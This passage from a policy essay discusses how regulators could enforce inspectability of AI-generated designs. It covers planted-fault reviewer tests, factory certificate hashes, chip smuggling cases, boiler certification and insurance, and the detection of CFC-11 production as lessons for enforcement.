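Firms and regulators will keep arguing about which designs are inspectable unless they can measure inspectability. The hidden faults that could reveal a gradual loosening of the rule could also serve as the test for admitting a new type of design.

An examiner takes 200 designs of that type, plants one known fault in each of 100 and leaves the other 100 unchanged. Reviewers who have had no contact with the designers receive all 200 in random order and get as much time for each as they would in ordinary work. They score a point only if they locate the fault and explain what harm it could do. The unchanged designs help identify reviewers who object to everything. A regulator might allow the type if reviewers find at least 80% of the faults and wrongly reject no more than 10% of the unchanged designs.

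Luck affects the score. If reviewers find 80 of 100 faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 72% to 88%. If they find 80% of only 25 faults, the range is about 64% to 96%. A regulator that wants to be confident that the true rate is at least 80% should therefore require reviewers to find about 87 of 100 faults.

Adding a second reviewer appears to help a great deal. If each finds 80% of faults and their mistakes are independent, both miss a given fault with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Together they find

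1 − 0.04 = 0.96, or 96%

But the calculation fails if the reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose both are unable to see the same 15 of the 100 faults, perhaps because they learned from the same textbooks. Each still finds 80, all from the 85 visible faults. The chance that both miss a given visible fault is (5/85)², or about 0.3%, so together they find just under 85 faults, not 96. A third reviewer with the same training would add almost nothing, because no number of such reviewers could find more than 85.

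The test can expose this problem because the examiner can count the faults both reviewers missed. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about four in a hundred. If both miss 15 or more, the regulator should look for a different kind of reviewer instead of another of the same kind. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diverse backups for AI components, and the same reasoning applies to the people and tools that check designs. Two reviewers who rely on explanations from the same language model may accept the same wrong explanation.

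Some of the planted faults should have nothing to do with normal use, to test whether reviewers look for misuse at all. For example, a buyer might be able to turn a power unit into a weapon by removing one part. Examiners would also have to keep inventing new faults, because a firm could otherwise train its generator on old tests until its designs passed without becoming any clearer.

### Fabrication

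A factory could refuse to build any design that lacks a certificate. It would compute a hash of the file it received, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and look for that hash in a public register of approved designs. This check takes seconds and doesn't reveal the design. Chip engineers already use software to confirm that the layout sent to the factory matches the circuit diagram, so reviewers could examine the readable diagram instead of the billions of shapes in the layout. The main drawback is delay, because engineers often make small changes until the last moment and each one would need a new certificate.

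Advanced chips are the best case for this checkpoint because a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of them. But even TSMC has produced chips for a customer it was supposed to refuse. In 2024 analysts took apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, and found a TSMC-made chip inside. It matched a chip TSMC had been making for Sophgo, another Chinese firm, which denied any business with Huawei. TSMC had the design file all along but didn't know who the real customer was.

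More chips escape control after they leave the factory. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A government that can't count smuggled chips more precisely than that can't tell whether its enforcement is improving. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips made by Nvidia, the leading supplier. The network's members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

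Smuggling wouldn't defeat a rule about what factories may build, since a smuggled chip with an approved design can still be inspected. But smugglers could use the same routes to bring in opaque products from foreign factories, and could supply computing power to unrestricted generators. Other industries have no equivalent of TSMC. Thousands of workshops can machine a metal part, and someone building in a garage may need only one of those workshops, or a 3D printer.

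### Certification or sale

Boilers show how a certificate can follow a product across borders. *The National Board & ASME Guide* (National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, 2026) describes how inspectors examine a manufacturer before ASME lets it stamp its products. They read the company's manual for controlling drawings, materials and welding, then watch the company follow it. A company with real work under way can't rely entirely on a mock-up in its demonstration. Each vessel must also comply with the law of the state or province where its owner will install it, and most of these governments require the manufacturer to register it with the National Board.

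Foreign manufacturers accept this because they want the customers. Over a quarter of the companies that ASME accredits to make pressure parts are outside the United States and Canada, according to ASME. A design-space restriction could likewise require a registered certificate before anyone sells or operates the product, as American ports required double hulls. The manufacturer would pay for the review, and the state would pay for a register and some inspectors.

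This checkpoint fails when a firm builds something other than what it submitted. Inspectors can respond by buying products at random and taking them apart, as the analysts did with the Huawei processor. If 1% of a firm's chips contain an unapproved circuit, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Opening a chip and photographing its layers is expensive, so inspectors would have to save this for products that could do serious harm. They also cannot sample a product that its maker never sells, such as a machine a company builds for its own factory.

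### Insurance

An insurer has its own reason to inspect a machine, because it pays if the machine explodes. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling boiler insurance with regular inspections in 1866, almost half a century before ASME's code. Many American states now accept an inspection by a qualified insurance inspector instead of sending their own. The team that reviews a boiler manufacturer normally includes someone from an authorised inspection agency, according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, and many of these agencies are insurers.

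An insurer of AI-designed machines could ask for the design file, the reviewers' findings and the right to visit. The owner would pay for this through the premium, which the insurer could lower for designs its inspectors understood. Firms would then have a financial reason to choose inspectable designs even where the law didn't require them.

An insurance policy caps what the insurer pays, so the insurer has too little reason to prevent a disaster, just like a firm that couldn't pay for one it caused. Policies also commonly exclude war, so an insurer has little reason to ask whether an army could turn a generator into a bomb. Insurers have no record of losses from which to set a premium for a new kind of machine, and competition may tempt them to guess low.

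An owner can also go without insurance, as OceanGate did with the Titan. The checkpoint works only where a government, a lender or a customer requires insurance.

### How scientists caught the makers of CFC-11

A firm that hides what it makes can get past all five checkpoints. This happened under the Montreal Protocol, whose members had agreed to end production of CFC-11 for nearly all uses by 2010. Manufacturers had used the gas mainly to make insulating foam. Old foam and refrigerators still leak it, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly. Instead they rose from about 2013. A team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) first documented the rise in 2018, according to CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado.

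Measurements at remote sites showed that emissions had risen, but not where the increase came from. Another team combined frequent readings from stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma with computer models that use weather data to simulate how pollution travels. As they recount in Dialogue Earth, the increase came mainly from in and around the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

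| Region and period | CFC-11 emissions (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| Eastern China, 2008–2012 | 7,200 |
| Eastern China, 2014–2017 | about 15,000 |
| Eastern China, 2019 | 5,000 |
| World, 2018 | about 70,000 |
| World, 2019 | 52,000 |

The Chinese figures come from *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021), and the global ones from NOAA (2021). *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* attributes around 60% of the global rise to eastern China, and nobody has traced the remaining 40% or so.

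Emissions of other gases helped show that factories were making new CFC-11, not just releasing old stocks. Park and colleagues found that emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, which can escape during CFC-11 production, were also higher than expected after 2013. Those emissions fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, as one would expect if production stopped first and the foam kept leaking CFC-11.

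China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that the studies and other investigations led to a government crackdown. Park and colleagues think the treaty's members avoided any substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer. But they estimate that eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more unreleased CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013. That is more than two years of global emissions at the 2019 rate, and much of it will eventually escape.

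Enforcement has been less successful with some related chemicals. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* found that the region was still emitting about 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, more than a decade after the ban on uses that release it. Factories are still allowed to make some banned chemicals as raw materials for other chemicals, and *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* points to unreported production in that supply chain. An exemption for designs used only in research could hide violations in the same way.

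Scientists caught the CFC-11 producers because the gas drifted across a border to instruments the producers didn't control. Even so, catching them took about five years. A chip or a molecule gives off no such signal, so regulators would have to depend on random purchases and whistleblowers.

### Trade measures and funding

The Montreal Protocol also gave governments reasons to join and stay. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. Members also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. A customs officer can test the gas in a refrigerator but can't tell from a clean circuit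 board what it was cleaned with. A ban on products designed with unrestricted generators would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

Money also helped. Since 1991 richer members have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that covers developing countries' additional costs of switching, and those countries also had extra time to comply. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty. It is hard to separate the effects of the trade measures, the fund, and the good substitutes that chemical companies found. The fund didn't prevent cheating in China, which had accepted money to close its CFC factories.

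Countries with a design-space restriction could similarly refuse uncertified products from countries without one. They could also pay for reviewers and test laboratories in poorer countries. These measures would work better for turbines and medical devices than for weapons, which governments often build for themselves.

### A minimum for firms and for states

A firm that wanted others to believe it was keeping the restriction would have to do at least the following:

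- Register a hash of each high-hazard design before building it, and keep the readable file and its explanation for inspectors.
- Submit those designs to reviewers it didn't choose, and publish how many planted faults they find.
- Let outside evaluators test every generator it runs, including internal ones, and disclose what it made them leave out.
- Carry insurance for high-hazard products, with a right for the insurer to inspect them.

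Few firms would do all this while rivals did none of it, so states would have to make it compulsory. They would need to do at least five things:

- Attach the rule to the product, so that nobody may build, sell or operate a high-hazard design without a certificate.
- Pay for reviewers and evaluators through a levy on the whole industry, and give them legal powers of entry.
- Buy and take apart products at random, and protect and reward employees who report violations.
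- Set penalties high enough that, after allowing for the chance of getting caught, breaking the rule doesn't pay.
- Recognise certificates from countries with equivalent tests, and refuse uncertified products from everywhere else.

For the few designs that people could build at home and that could kill many others, states would also have to control the necessary materials, as they already do with uranium and some chemicals.

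### Cost, power and lost innovation

The first objection to this system is that it would be too expensive. If a country reviewed 20,000 designs a year at $30,000 each, it would spend $600 million before paying for any random inspections, and small firms would struggle most because they spread the cost over fewer products. The best answer is to review only designs that could do serious harm. A chair or a phone case doesn't need a certificate, whatever program designed it. The levy could also pay for a small firm's first few reviews. Regulators would still have to decide which designs are hazardous before anyone has examined them, and they would sometimes be wrong.

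Critics could also object that the system concentrates power. A government could withhold certificates from companies it disliked, and large firms might lobby for tests that only they could afford. Reviewers would hold secrets that thieves and foreign governments would want. Several independent review bodies, public reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would reduce these dangers. But if firms could choose among the bodies, they would pick the most lenient, so the regulator should assign reviewers at random and drop those who miss too many planted faults. Firms could keep the full files on their own premises, with only the hashes in a central register. Even so, the state would gain a new power over engineering, and a government that abuses its other powers would probably abuse this one.

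The most serious objection is that people would never get to use some good designs. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled explanation of how it works, and a strict inspectability rule would have kept it from their patients. Limited waivers could allow some such designs, and better explanations from AI could make others inspectable. For medicines, regulators already have a good substitute for understanding, because they can test a drug on a few volunteers and stop if it harms them. A restriction could accept such trials instead of an explanation wherever a failure would stay small and be reversible. That exception shouldn't cover a molecule that spreads by itself, since its first trial outside a laboratory might be impossible to stop.
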